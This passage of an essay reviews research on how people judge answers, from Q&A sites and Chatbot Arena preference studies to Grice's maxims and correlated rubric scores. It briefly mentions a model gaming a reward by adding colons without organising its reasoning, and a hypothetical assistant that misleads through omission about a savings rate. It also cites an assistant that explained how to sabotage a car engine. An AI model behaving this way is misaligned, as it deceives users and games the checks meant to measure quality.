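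The four groups are based on the sorters' judgments about which qualities seemed similar in meaning. Those judgments are useful for organising a checklist, but they don't show that someone can judge the qualities separately, or that improving one leaves the value of the others unchanged.

### What people praise on question-and-answer sites

Users of business data mostly consult records. Websites where users answer each other's questions are closer to conversation, and they became popular research subjects in the late 2000s.

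For *A Multi-Dimensional Model for Assessing the Quality of Answers in Social Q&A* (2009), Zhu, Bernhard and Gurevych began by reading the 185 answers and 41 comments posted in response to the question "How do I write a good answer?" on Answerbag, a social Q&A site. They noted the qualities that each one mentioned. For example, they extracted readability and politeness from advice to avoid abbreviations, check spelling and not curse. Readability came up 29 times, truthfulness and politeness 28 times each, relevance 18 times, informativeness 17 times and conciseness 9 times.

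Zhu and colleagues then read the official advice of Answerbag, WikiAnswers and Yahoo! Answers. All three sites stressed readability, politeness, informativeness and relevance, but only one mentioned truthfulness. The researchers suspected that the sites didn't want to scare people out of posting. They also compared 20 answers by experts on trees with Answerbag answers on the same topic, and added expertise as a dimension, which neither the users' advice nor the guidelines had suggested. Expertise clearly separated the two answers in 16 of the 20 pairs.

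The researchers' final list has thirteen dimensions: informativeness, politeness, completeness, readability, relevance, conciseness, truthfulness, level of detail, originality, objectivity, novelty, usefulness and expertise. Some are hard to tell apart. For example, informativeness means a suitable amount of information, and level of detail means a suitable degree of detail. Usefulness is an odd entry because it could result from all the others. The researchers had not yet tested whether the dimensions predict which answers people prefer.

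The counts reflect what comes to mind when people advise strangers. People might mention a quality often because answers often lack it. Politeness may rank alongside truthfulness on Answerbag because rude answers were common there, not because readers would give up a true answer for a polite one.

Kim and Oh (2009), in *Users' relevance criteria for evaluating answers in a social Q and A*, studied choices that people had actually made. On Yahoo! Answers, the person who asked a question could pick the best answer and leave a comment. They analysed 2,140 such comments from December 2007, assuming that the comments reflected the reasons for the choice. They found 23 criteria and sorted them into six classes: content, cognitive, utility, information sources, extrinsic and socioemotional. Many of the criteria had appeared in earlier studies of how people judge the relevance of documents, but the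 socioemotional class was larger than in those studies because people on the site were also dealing with one another.

How much each criterion mattered depended on the subject. Socioemotional criteria were popular in discussion categories, content criteria in topic-specific categories, and utility in self-help. Someone who asks how to unblock a sink can try the advice and report that it worked, which isn't possible for someone who asks what others think of a film.

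The questioner's comment is better evidence of why they chose an answer than general advice is, but it is also a public thank-you to a stranger. People may praise an answer's kindness out of politeness, even if they chose it for its facts.

Outsiders can often recognise which answers questioners liked. When paid raters scored answers from Yahoo! Answers on 13 criteria, with five raters for each answer, their scores agreed well with the questioners' own ratings. Information from the answerers' profiles also helped to predict quality, although it describes the person rather than the answer.

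### Reasons inferred from choices between AI answers

Most records of which AI answer people preferred don't include their reasons, so *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used a language model to supply them.

The researchers used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They kept only English conversations with a single question and a clear winner, which left 18,319 choices. For each one, they gave GPT-4o the question, both answers and the user's choice, and asked for the most likely "stylistic" reasons for that choice. GPT-4o had to phrase each reason as a preference for more of some quality, such as "conciseness", and add a more detailed version, such as "single-line lambda function" for code.

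This produced 4,469 different labels. Many meant much the same, so the researchers had GPT-4o merge them in batches until 230 categories remained. They then kept the categories that applied to at least 1% of the choices. There were 21, and these were the most common:

| Category | Share of choices | Labels merged into it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 48% | 474 |
| Thoroughness | 39% | 414 |
| Accuracy | 29% | 248 |
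| Conciseness | 15% | 28 |
| Relevance | 15% | 202 |
| Engagement | 11% | 237 |
| Innovation | 5% | 96 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because GPT-4o usually gave two reasons for a choice. The other 14 categories, which include practicality, following instructions, humour and helpfulness, each applied to fewer than 5% of choices.

The 48% share means that GPT-4o gave a reason from the clarity category for about half of the choices, not that clarity accounts for half of what people want. That category is very broad and includes labels such as "situational awareness", while conciseness has only 28 labels, nearly all about being short or simple. The word "stylistic" in the instructions may also have steered GPT-4o away from citing accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues point out that certain reasons are also more likely in these data. Many of the questions are technical, and the models ranged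 from GPT-4 to much weaker ones. When one of two answers is muddled, clarity is an obvious reason to prefer the other.

#### What "over 89%" measures

In their abstract, Vodrahalli and colleagues write that the 21 categories capture over 89% of "preference variation across individuals". The figure measures how much of GPT-4o's labelling fits into those categories, although the wording suggests that it measures how well they account for differences between people's choices. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe it as a share of the 4,469 labels. The label counts they list for the 21 categories add up to only 2,752, or 62%, so they may have counted common labels more than once in the 89% figure.

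Categories can have high coverage and still explain nothing about the choices. The researchers told GPT-4o which answer had won before it named a reason. If two users saw the same two answers, it could name thoroughness for the one who chose the longer answer and conciseness for the one who chose the shorter. The categories would cover both choices, but they couldn't have predicted either. To measure explained variation, the researchers would have had to hide the choice and see how often the categories predicted the winner.

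The title's comparison with a "basis" is also too strong. In mathematics, no direction in a basis can be built from the others. The merging process didn't check whether the categories were independent in this way, and some plainly overlap. For example, "informative" is separate from "thoroughness", and the relevance category includes the label "relevance and accuracy".

#### How people checked the inferred reasons

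Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the reasons GPT-4o gave for people's preferences between answers. They recruited 50 people through the survey site Prolific. Each person saw 20 pairs of answers, was told which answer most people preferred, and ticked every reason that seemed to apply. The six options were GPT-4o's reason for that preference, four reasons from other choices (some on the same topic or in the same category), and "other reason(s)". People ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time. Three language models ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 90% of the time.

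Because "other" was rarely used, the researchers concluded that their categories cover over 90% of real human preferences. But the raters were explaining other people's choices, and the alternatives were sometimes easy to rule out. One question asked for three short statements that are true of both cars and computers, and the options included "short and to the point" and the irrelevant "concise explanation of the sonnet's theme". The test shows that GPT-4o gave plausible reasons, but the people who had made the choices never said whether those reasons were theirs.

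Vodrahalli and colleagues checked some categories more directly by training two small models on choices from one category at a time. Training on choices labelled "concise" made one model's answers about 60% shorter, so that label reflected a real difference between answers. Training clearly improved the quality in question for about 40% of the categories, as scored by a model judge. Clarity was not among them, even though it was the most common reason, and one model scored lower for clarity after training on it. Training may have worked better for concision because length is one simple property, while the clarity category combines hundreds of loosely related ones.

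Ranking models by category also separated some that were close together overall and changed the order of others. GPT-4 won most often overall, but when the researchers counted only choices about conciseness, GPT-3.5 came first and GPT-4 came third. Palm 2 fell from sixth to fourteenth.

As on Yahoo! Answers, reasons varied by topic. People asking about computing hardly ever chose an answer for its humour or engagement. Both mattered more in the arts and humanities, where accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness were still common reasons, but less so than average. The meaning of conciseness could also vary by topic, since in computing it often meant compact code. How far a rubric can adapt to such differences depends on what its writer knows about the question.

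### Criteria that have to predict the choice

Other researchers have judged criteria by how well they predict which answer people chose. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version of this approach, the compositional preference model, as an alternative to training a model to give one unexplained score. The compositional preference model is a forerunner of today's rubric-based rewards.

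They picked 13 features themselves, including whether an answer was factually correct, easy to understand, relevant, biased, repetitive or too long. A language model scored each answer on each feature, and the researchers added the answer's length as a fourteenth. They then fitted a weight to every feature so that the weighted scores predicted people's choices as well as possible:

chance that people prefer answer 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λ₁₄d₁₄

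Here d is how much higher answer 1 scored than answer 2 on a feature, and λ is that feature's weight. If the differences cancel out, s is 0 and the predicted chance is 50%. As s grows, the chance approaches 100%. These weights came from people's behaviour, whereas somebody chose the weights in the ibuprofen rubric.

To test the method, Go and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt and picked the one with the highest score. On a set of conversations with an AI assistant, another language model rated the picked answer above a randomly chosen one 74% of the time, compared with 59% when a conventional scoring model built on the same small language model made the pick. On a set of questions from online forums, the figures were 58% and 56%. The experiment showed that breaking a preference into named features could work, but it couldn't show which criteria people use, because the researchers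 had chosen the features in advance. One of the features was "helpful for the original poster", so the list again included helpfulness, the quality it was meant to break down.

#### Reconstructing principles from choices

The Inverse Constitutional AI method uses a language model to find the criteria. It is named after "constitutions", lists of written principles for AI models to follow. The model is given examples of people's choices between answers and proposes principles that might explain them, such as "prefer the answer with more detail". A model then uses a selection of these principles to predict people's choices between answers it hasn't seen before.

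Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tried this with six combinations of models on three collections of choices, including Chatbot Arena. On average, a model judge with the list guessed 64.5% of the new choices correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. People don't choose consistently, so no list could be right every time, but this is far from 89%. The two figures don't conflict, because 64.5% is the share of choices predicted correctly and 89% is the share of labels that fit a category.

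Clifford and colleagues also measured each principle's *coverage*, the share of comparisons to which it applies, and its *accuracy*, the share of those comparisons in which it favours the answer that people chose. A principle about tone could apply to every comparison and still favour the chosen answer only half the time. Many of the principles that the models first proposed were so narrow that they had almost no coverage, while broader ones tended to be vague. When the researchers had a model discard weak principles and rewrite mediocre ones, coverage and accuracy improved, but the judge's guesses got only about one percentage point better.

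A list of principles doesn't settle which answer is better when the principles favour different ones. Clifford and colleagues also applied the same lists by counting each principle as a vote for one answer or an abstention. The vote picked the same winner as the model judge only 73% of the time. Models also differed in how they applied the principles. When two models both found that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% when the same model applied it twice. The judge's decisions therefore depended partly on the judge as well as on the principles.

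Quite different lists of reasons also reconstructed the choices about equally well. If two lists predict the same choices, researchers can't tell from the choices alone which list people had in mind.

#### Features that nobody would call reasons

In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) found features without looking at the choice between two answers. They took 1,000 answers that people had preferred and had GPT-4o describe what distinguished each one from five others. After removing duplicates and rare features, they kept the ones that best helped another model predict the text of the answers. They then scored answers on these features and fit weights to people's choices, as Go and colleagues had done.

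| Features used | Correct predictions, AI conversations | Correct predictions, forum answers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 chosen by experts | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| 5 found automatically | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| 14 found automatically | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| 50 found automatically | 68.1% | 67.9% |

With 50 features, the automatic list was about as good as the one experts designed. Some of its features resemble ordinary criteria, such as giving detailed explanations and examples. Others are trivial or tied to particular answers. They include using a colon to introduce content, ending with a character that isn't a letter, and lacking detailed descriptions of the benefits of olive oil.

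A feature can help predict which answer people choose without being part of their reason for choosing it. Hardly anyone prefers an answer because it contains a colon, for example, but colons often introduce lists, and people may like lists or the organised thinking that tends to go with them. Bravansky and colleagues wanted features that describe the data, so this isn't a flaw in their method. It is a problem for anyone who treats those features as human criteria, and a bigger problem for a developer who rewards them, because a model can add colons without organising its reasoning.

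#### Directions that are independent by construction

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for separate dimensions of preference in the numbers that a language model uses to represent text. Their smallest model represents each answer with 2,048 numbers. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, they subtracted the rejected answer's numbers from the preferred answer's. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

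Each direction can serve as a scoring rule, and Luo and colleagues tested the top 100 on comparisons grouped by attribute. In the smallest model, direction 9 picked the right answer in 96% of the comparisons about humour, and a conventional single score did so in 69%. This is good evidence that one overall score hides differences that matter to people.

However, the directions are not a list of human criteria. Direction 9 was also among the best for user-friendliness, and direction 12 was the best for both storytelling and creative language. In a larger model, different directions did best on these attributes. The researchers interpreted the directions only afterwards, by checking which of the 100 did best on each attribute, and did not examine every direction by hand.

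Principal component analysis produces directions at right angles from any data, even when the underlying causes are tightly connected, so the right angles don't show that preferences have independent parts. The attributes that people have names for did overlap. When Luo and colleagues calculated how much weight to give each direction for each attribute, the weights for storytelling and humour were very similar, with a correlation of about 0.87.

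### Reasons that annotators write themselves

The most direct way to find out why someone chose an answer is to ask them when they choose it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this at the chip company NVIDIA in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared pairs of AI answers and justified every choice in 10 to 50 words. Three to five people judged each pair. The published collection has 40,476 comparisons.

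The researchers counted how many justifications contained certain common words. About 49% had a word about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and almost the same share had one about coherence, such as "clear", "relevant" or "repetitive". Words about length or detail appeared in 31%, words about general helpfulness in 17%, and words about complexity in 9%. In science and technology, the share for correctness was 62%.

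Correctness is therefore much more prominent here than accuracy was in the reasons GPT-4o inferred, where it came well behind clarity. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the correctness group also includes words about completeness, which Vodrahalli and colleagues would have put under thoroughness. The length of the justifications also matters, because people who have room for only one or two sentences leave out some of their reasons. In an earlier collection, where annotators wrote more than twice as much, 68% of justifications mentioned correctness.

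The annotators were also following instructions from Wang and colleagues, who told them to base their preference first on overall helpfulness, then on correctness and completeness, and then on coherence and clarity. They were normally supposed to use length and complexity only to break ties. Annotators who judged code had to check that it contained enough comments and followed established styles, and their justifications mentioned length and complexity more often than justifications for general questions did. The justifications therefore show how trained people applied particular guidelines, and someone using a chatbot at home may care about other things.

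Even so, written reasons can provide information that is missing from the choice alone. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an earlier HelpSteer collection. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the assistant says that it doesn't speak whatever language that is and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, which is longer, it says that it is there to help and that it doesn't know the words "flurk" and "glooben", and asks what they mean. The annotator preferred the longer answer.

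The annotator praised the longer answer for its open and considerate tone, and called the short one "a little snarky" and its request for English dismissive. The explanation didn't mention detail, but someone who saw only the choice could easily conclude that the annotator wanted more of it. A model trained on that mistaken conclusion might have written a longer answer that was just as rude.

Bell and colleagues conclude that several different principles fit the same choice. For example, people who prefer a long, friendly answer to a short, dismissive one might value detail or friendliness. More choices can rule some principles out. If people also preferred short, friendly answers to long, dismissive ones, detail would seem a poor explanation. But if friendly answers are usually longer, as they may well be, detail and friendliness will keep predicting the same choices.

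Bell and colleagues used the written reasons to produce a new constitution and compared it with one inferred from choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both, 41 preferred the new one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasons, because half of the new constitution came from a separate survey about people's values, and many participants liked it for its attention to safety, ethics and fairness. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they didn't clearly prefer those from either constitution, so ratings of individual principles didn't predict which constitution people preferred as a whole.

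The survey about values also shows how much the criteria people mention depend on the question. Before talking to the models in the study, its respondents described the principles that AI should follow. Bell and colleagues looked for words connected with six themes in these descriptions and in the HelpSteer annotators' reasons for particular choices.

| Theme | Reasons for particular choices | General statements of values |
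|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |

Tone came up seven times as often in the general statements as in the comparisons, and fairness about sixteen times as often. Bell and colleagues explain that a principle rarely comes up in comparisons if the models already follow it. When both answers are fair and safe, an annotator has to choose on other grounds, however much they care about fairness and safety.

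The same effect may explain why politeness seems to matter less on Chatbot Arena than on Answerbag. On Answerbag, where anyone could post, politeness came up as often as truthfulness. None of the 21 categories from Chatbot Arena is specifically about politeness, and the closest ones, which include labels about tone and empathy, applied to only 1.3% and 3.1% of the choices. Users of AI models may value politeness as much as Answerbag users did, but they seldom have to choose between a polite answer and a rude one.

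## How closely do those criteria match the maxims?

The table below arranges three of the lists under Grice's headings. The dimensions for business data come from Wang and Strong, the criteria for question-and-answer sites from Zhu and colleagues, and the categories for Chatbot Arena from Vodrahalli and colleagues. The placements are based on the researchers' definitions and examples as well as the names. A question mark means another row would fit almost as well. Some criteria, such as usefulness, restate the aim of the whole answer, so they appear beside the cooperative principle instead of a particular maxim.

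| | Business data | Question-and-answer sites | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | completeness, appropriate amount of data | informativeness, completeness, level of detail | thoroughness, informativeness |
| Quality | accuracy, believability (?), objectivity (?) | truthfulness, objectivity (?) | accuracy |
| Relation | relevance | relevance | relevance, focus, context |
| Manner | interpretability, ease of understanding, consistent representation, concise representation | readability, conciseness | clarity, organisation, conciseness (?) |
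| Cooperative principle | added value | usefulness | helpfulness, practicality, customisation, following instructions (?) |
| No counterpart | reputation, timeliness (?), accessibility, access security | politeness, originality, novelty, expertise | engagement, innovation, diversity, empathy and insight, humour, tone, guidance, efficiency |

Each of Grice's headings has at least one counterpart in every list, but many of the listed criteria have no counterpart in Grice. The last row makes this remainder look bigger than it is, because the eight Chatbot Arena categories without a counterpart are mostly rare. When the 21 categories are weighted by how often they applied, about 81% of the total falls under the four headings, 5% under the cooperative principle and 14% under neither. On Answerbag, a quarter of users' mentions have no counterpart, mainly because so many people brought up politeness.

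### Doubtful placements

Conciseness is hard to assign to a single maxim. Grice put it under Manner, and so does *The Gricean Maxims in NLP* (Krause and Vossen, 2024), a survey of how researchers have used the maxims in language technology. But the survey also describes a 1999 program that used the maxim of Quantity to keep its descriptions of plans concise.

Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, distinguish Quantity, which concerns which units of information a response contains, from Manner, which concerns how efficiently it conveys them. Shortening "It would generally be advisable to take it together with food" to "Take it with food" is a change in Manner, because the reader still learns the same thing. Leaving the warning about ulcers out of the ibuprofen answer also shortens it, but the reader loses information, which makes it a change in Quantity.

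By that standard, conciseness belongs under Manner in the two older lists, since Wang and Strong treat it as a matter of format and Zhu and colleagues define it as "compact presentation". The Chatbot Arena category is harder to place. Vodrahalli and colleagues show a model's answers to a question about keeping AI models interpretable, before and after it was trained on choices labelled "concise". Before training, the model gave a numbered list of techniques, including sparsity, low-rank approximations, weight regularisation and feature selection. Afterwards it described only sparse models and decision trees. The answer was shorter mainly because it gave less information, which is a change in Quantity.

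The Chatbot Arena list also has no category for the right amount of information, because every reason had to be a wish for "more" of something, and the right amount can't be expressed that way. Instead, the list has separate categories for thoroughness and conciseness. "Appropriate amount of data" and the "suitable amount of information" that Zhu and colleagues call informativeness are much closer to what Grice had in mind.

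Objectivity, which Zhu and colleagues define as impartiality, could go under Quality because biased writers sometimes say false things. But a writer can also be biased by choosing only the true facts that favour one side, which is a failure of Quantity. Believability depends on the reader, who may doubt a true claim or accept a false one. Even "truthfulness" on the question-and-answer list means a "trustable answer", which isn't quite the same as a true one.

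Following instructions doesn't correspond to a single maxim. Giving six sentences to someone who asked for three violates the maxim of quantity, while giving a paragraph to someone who asked for a table violates the maxim of manner.

Grice's maxim against saying things without adequate evidence has no clear counterpart in any of the lists. An assistant that guesses a date correctly gives an accurate answer but still breaks that maxim. Traceability might have been a close match, but Wang and Strong dropped that dimension.

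### What Grice left out on purpose

Grice left aesthetic, social and moral norms, such as politeness, off his list. According to the reworded version of his text in The Grice Club's *H. P. Grice* (2020), he kept them separate because he thought the conversational maxims had a special connection with the purpose of conversation.

Among the leftover criteria, engagement, humour and innovation are largely aesthetic. Politeness and tone are social, as are the socioemotional criteria that Kim and Oh found on Yahoo! Answers, and Schwellenbach's principle of social conformity would cover many of these. Safety is moral, and it isn't on any of the three lists. ("Access security" is about keeping data away from people who shouldn't see them.) Grice left such norms out deliberately, so these gaps aren't an objection to his theory of conversation, but they do show that his four headings don't cover everything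 people want from an answer.

The shared name "originality" is misleading because it refers to two different criteria. On the question-and-answer list, it means that the writer hasn't copied the answer from somewhere else. On Chatbot Arena, it is one of the labels within innovation and refers to creativity, which Zhu and colleagues call novelty.

Reputation and expertise describe the source of an answer rather than the answer itself. They help readers who can't check the facts and have to decide whom to trust. Timeliness partly overlaps with Grice's maxims, because an out-of-date figure may be false or irrelevant. But it also covers figures that reach their users too late, a problem that rarely arises in face-to-face conversation.

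### Which criteria depend on the task?

Wang and Strong put relevance, completeness and the appropriate amount of data in their contextual group, and accuracy in the intrinsic group. In Grice's terms, whether an answer satisfies Relation or Quantity depends on the user's task, while Quality depends mostly on the facts. Someone can check whether a figure in a sales report is correct without knowing its purpose, but has to know what the report's readers must decide to judge whether it is complete. Wang and Strong gave a similar reason for moving completeness from accuracy to relevance, saying that people could interpret it in light of their task.

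Grice ties the first maxim of Quantity to the current purposes of the exchange, but he doesn't mention purposes in the maxims of Quality. Shortening the maxims to a list such as "true, informative, relevant, clear" hides this difference, because all four then look like properties that a text has or lacks regardless of who is reading.

Wang and Strong describe an image system for US aircraft carriers whose designers accounted for this dependence instead of trying to define a relevant image in general. Naval researchers saw the need for the system during the 1991 Gulf War. Its users would say whether they were planning a strike or assessing damage, and then specify the location, age, resolution and type of target for the images they needed.

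The boundary between the groups isn't perfectly sharp. Reputation and believability are in the intrinsic group, although both depend on what people think. The accuracy a figure needs can also depend on its use. A driver would call "50 kilometres" accurate for a distance of 48, but a surveyor wouldn't. Wang and Strong treat ease of understanding as a matter of representation, but a nurse may easily understand an explanation that a patient doesn't.

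### Could the shared names come from writing guides?

The people and models that produced the lists learned the same vocabulary, which weakens the overlap in names as evidence. Language models learn from text that includes style guides, marking schemes and advice on good writing. When researchers ask a model why someone preferred an answer, it may output "clarity" because clarity is a standard virtue in such texts, even if the person had a different reason.

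The method used by Vodrahalli and colleagues doesn't rule this out. When they asked GPT-4o to merge similar reasons, they gave it examples in which "brevity" became "concise", "clarity" stayed "clarity", and "adherence to user request" became "follows instructions". All three resulting names are among the final 21 categories. The people who later checked the reasons chose from phrases GPT-4o had written, and the researchers attributed these people's lower agreement with GPT-4o to noise in human responses. But models trained on similar texts would also be likely to agree with one another more than with people.

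Lists made by people can also repeat earlier advice or research. Zhu and colleagues drew partly on the websites' own writing advice, and users may have repeated that advice or what they had learned at school. Wang and Strong prompted their first respondents with attributes from earlier research. Grice's "Be brief" and "Be orderly" are also advice a teacher might give on a student's essay.

To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to study people choosing between answers for their own purposes. Each person would explain the choice immediately, in their own words and without guidelines. Other people would then sort the explanations by similarity, without category names supplied in advance. Finally, the researchers would test whether the resulting groups predict the original participants' choices between new pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, such as the order of the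 facts. If people who had cited clarity were no more likely than others to prefer the better-ordered version, "clarity" would probably be a stock phrase. Repeating the study in countries where schools teach different ideas of good writing would make it more convincing.

Two studies of AI answers use parts of this design. *DSArena* (2026) uses 2,038 votes on the work of AI agents that analyse data, and examines both people's subjective reasons and measured features of the reports. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) relates about 137,000 votes on French-language answers to their formatting, length and language. Because the answers come from 116 models, the study can also separate the effects of a style from the habits of particular models. It doesn't need a language model to guess anyone's reasons, so writing guides can't influence the results through those guesses. However, measured features aren't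 necessarily reasons, and longer answers tend to contain more bold text and lists.

### What readers infer from an answer

Even if the criteria and maxims had the same names, that wouldn't show that they play the same role in communication, because hearers also use the maxims to infer what speakers imply.

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a savings account is a good place for money they won't need for two years. The assistant replies, "It pays 5%, the highest rate on the market. You can open it online with £1." Both sentences are true, but the rate drops to 1% after three months. The person will probably assume that the 5% rate lasts, because an assistant that knew about the two years and was trying to help would have mentioned the drop.

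If the assistant had added, "I don't know how long that rate lasts," it still wouldn't have mentioned the drop. A rubric with criteria for accuracy, relevance, clarity and mentioning the drop would give both answers the same score, because both meet the first three and fail the last. But the first answer leaves the reader with a false belief. The added sentence prevents that belief by cancelling the implicature, and gives the reader something to look up.

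The assistant breaks the first maxim of Quantity by leaving out the drop, but the reader ends up as badly misinformed as if the assistant had broken Quality. A judge who checked every sentence for truth would find nothing wrong. The rubric's writer could add a criterion against misleading the reader, but to apply it the judge would have to start from the question, assume as the reader does that the answer includes whatever matters most, and work out what the reader will conclude. The reader is still right to expect accuracy, relevance and completeness, but is misled here by relying on all three together.

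Criteria can also come from thinking about such inferences. Krause and Vossen describe rules that Ehud Reiter devised in 1990 for programs that describe an object so that a hearer can identify it. The program should be brief, leave out unnecessary details and prefer certain kinds of words, because otherwise hearers may draw false implicatures. For example, if there is only one dog in a garden and someone mentions "the brown dog", a hearer may wrongly infer that there is another dog, so leaving out "brown" helps prevent a mistake as well as saving time.

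Krause and Vossen's survey covers 78 publications from 1990 to 2024. Some researchers used the maxims as criteria, for instance to assess reports that a program wrote from vehicle-simulator data. Others used them for inference. One group learned general rules from news articles by assuming that journalists leave out what readers can work out for themselves.

Researchers have also tested whether language models can draw such inferences. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models read short stories and chose what a character meant by flouting a maxim. In a Korean test, models leaned towards literal meanings. *Gricean Maxims in LLM Development*, a small preliminary test, reports that several newer models switched less flexibly between literal and implied meanings than GPT-3.5 did. Its results are hard to interpret because the abstract attributes the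 same success to GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another. All of these models are now old. Understanding a character's hint is also a different skill from noticing what one's own answer will lead a reader to believe.

### What happens when researchers apply the maxims to AI?

To measure the maxims, researchers have to define them more narrowly, and the definitions can end up far from Grice's. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023) replaces Manner with fluency, Quantity with informativity, Quality with consistency and Relation with coherence. It suggests estimating fluency from the probability a language model assigns to a text, without considering the conversation. Consistency includes agreement with an invented personality, such as that of a 40-year-old male accountant. A chatbot given that personality would pass this version of Quality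 by saying it was an accountant, even though the statement is false.

Galetzka and colleagues also added a fifth category for social norms, inspired by Grice's remark about politeness. It covers insults, dangerous advice and agreement with hateful remarks, so it includes moral norms as well as social ones.

Miehling and colleagues kept Grice's four headings, reworded them and added two maxims. *Benevolence* means avoiding rudeness, insensitivity and harm, and refusing harmful requests. *Transparency* means being open about what one knows, what one can do and what one is unwilling to discuss. Benevolence covers norms that Grice had set aside. Transparency is closer to his theory, since an assistant that hides the limits of its knowledge may be speaking without adequate evidence. Being open about a refusal resembles what he called opting out, but Miehling and colleagues make it a duty.

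The new maxim can conflict with the old ones. Galetzka and colleagues give "I don't know!" as an example of an uninformative reply, because it would fit almost any question. Miehling and colleagues complain that people rating Google's LaMDA model often marked it down for giving that reply when asked about its favourite island. They think the reply was right, since a model has no such preference. Whether "I don't know" is evasive or honest depends on what else the speaker could have said.

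Miehling and colleagues then asked three open models, two versions of Llama 3 and one of Mixtral, to judge 1,000 conversations on 12 separate requirements, and labelled 50 of the conversations by hand for comparison. The largest model was least accurate on responses it judged to be going along with a harmful request, though 50 conversations are too few for precise error rates. In one conversation, a user asked which wires to cut to "mess with" a car engine, and the assistant explained. The judge marked the response as a shift away from the topic because, according to its explanation, the assistant shouldn't have given such instructions. The response was on topic, and the judge had confused being harmful with being irrelevant.

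People also find it hard to assign an improvement to a single maxim. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the Gricean Maxims to a Human-LLM Interaction Cycle*, held four workshops with ten designers, communication experts and regular users of language models. The participants produced 102 ideas for improving AI tools, which the researchers condensed into nine design considerations. At least five of the nine served more than one maxim. Letting users control the level of detail, for example, helped with both Quantity and Relation.

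#### The 2026 audit

In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) applied the maxims on a much larger scale. They collected about 376,000 questions from Reddit communities connected with seven countries and had three models answer each one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, then judged whether each answer satisfied each of the four maxims. By its judgments, the models usually satisfied Quality but tended to be wordy, and Gemma 3 generally followed the maxims best.

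To check the judge, two people looked at 150 answers and said whether they accepted its labels:

| Maxim | Accepted by first annotator | Accepted by second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 94% | 92% |
| Quantity | 71% | 82% |
| Manner | 71% | 84% |
| Relation | 51% | 73% |

The high figures for Quality don't show that the judge could recognise true answers. Pawar and colleagues defined Quality as *appearing* "stylistically genuine and reliable", and state that their maxims don't cover factual correctness, so a confident, well-written falsehood could pass. The annotators also saw the judge's label before deciding whether it was right, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

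For Relation, the first annotator accepted the judge's labels at about the rate expected by chance. The two annotators also agreed with each other less about Relation than about any other maxim, possibly because a reliable-sounding style can be recognised from the text alone, while relevance depends on what the person wanted. That would fit Wang and Strong's distinction between intrinsic and contextual qualities. But the judge's limited ability may also explain the result, and Pawar and colleagues did not repeat the full audit with a stronger judge. When they tried Gemma as the judge on a test set, it agreed with Llama 73% of the time.

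Pawar and colleagues point out that the maxims reflect Western expectations about directness and brevity, so a judge may mark down an indirect or elaborate answer that people in another country would find appropriate. The researchers therefore use the maxim scores to compare models within a country, but not to conclude that answers for one country are worse than those for another.

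## Can each criterion be judged on its own?

When people or models score answers on several criteria, the scores usually rise and fall together, so an answer that scores high for accuracy tends to score high for clarity too. The qualities may occur together, because writers who understand a subject are more likely to get the facts right and explain them well. The definitions may also overlap, so that one fault lowers two scores. Or the judge may not have kept the criteria apart. Psychologists call it a *halo effect* when an overall impression influences the separate ratings. Edward Thorndike described this effect in people's ratings in 1920. For example, a reader who likes the friendly tone of the ibuprofen answer might also rate it too highly for completeness.

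Correlated criteria can still deserve separate points, as with the side effect and the ulcer warning, but we can't tell from the correlation alone whether they do. But if there is a strong halo effect, five scores contain little more information than one, however good the rubric is.

### Five scores for a consulting report

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three AI research agents on 70 management consulting tasks, such as advising an Indian maker of car parts on whether to enter the European market. A former consultant scored each of the 210 reports from 0 to 3 on five criteria: data integrity (accurate facts and figures), analytical rigour, relevance and focus, execution precision (correct calculations and other operations) and format.

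An experienced consultant had revised the rubric so that the criteria wouldn't overlap, but the scores on every pair of criteria were still correlated. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged 0.60, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Asthana and colleagues think the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities rather than five, but they haven't yet run the factor analysis that would test this.

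Data integrity and execution precision had the highest correlation, and all three explanations could apply. An agent that invents its input figures will also get its calculations wrong. A wrong total is both an inaccurate figure and a failed calculation, so the definitions still overlap. The same person also gave all five scores for a report, so a halo effect was possible.

Complete failures also raise the correlations between criteria. Seven of the 70 reports from OpenAI's o3 agent got a zero on every criterion, and no other report got a zero on any. The lowest correlation was between data integrity and format, perhaps because an agent can present invented figures neatly.

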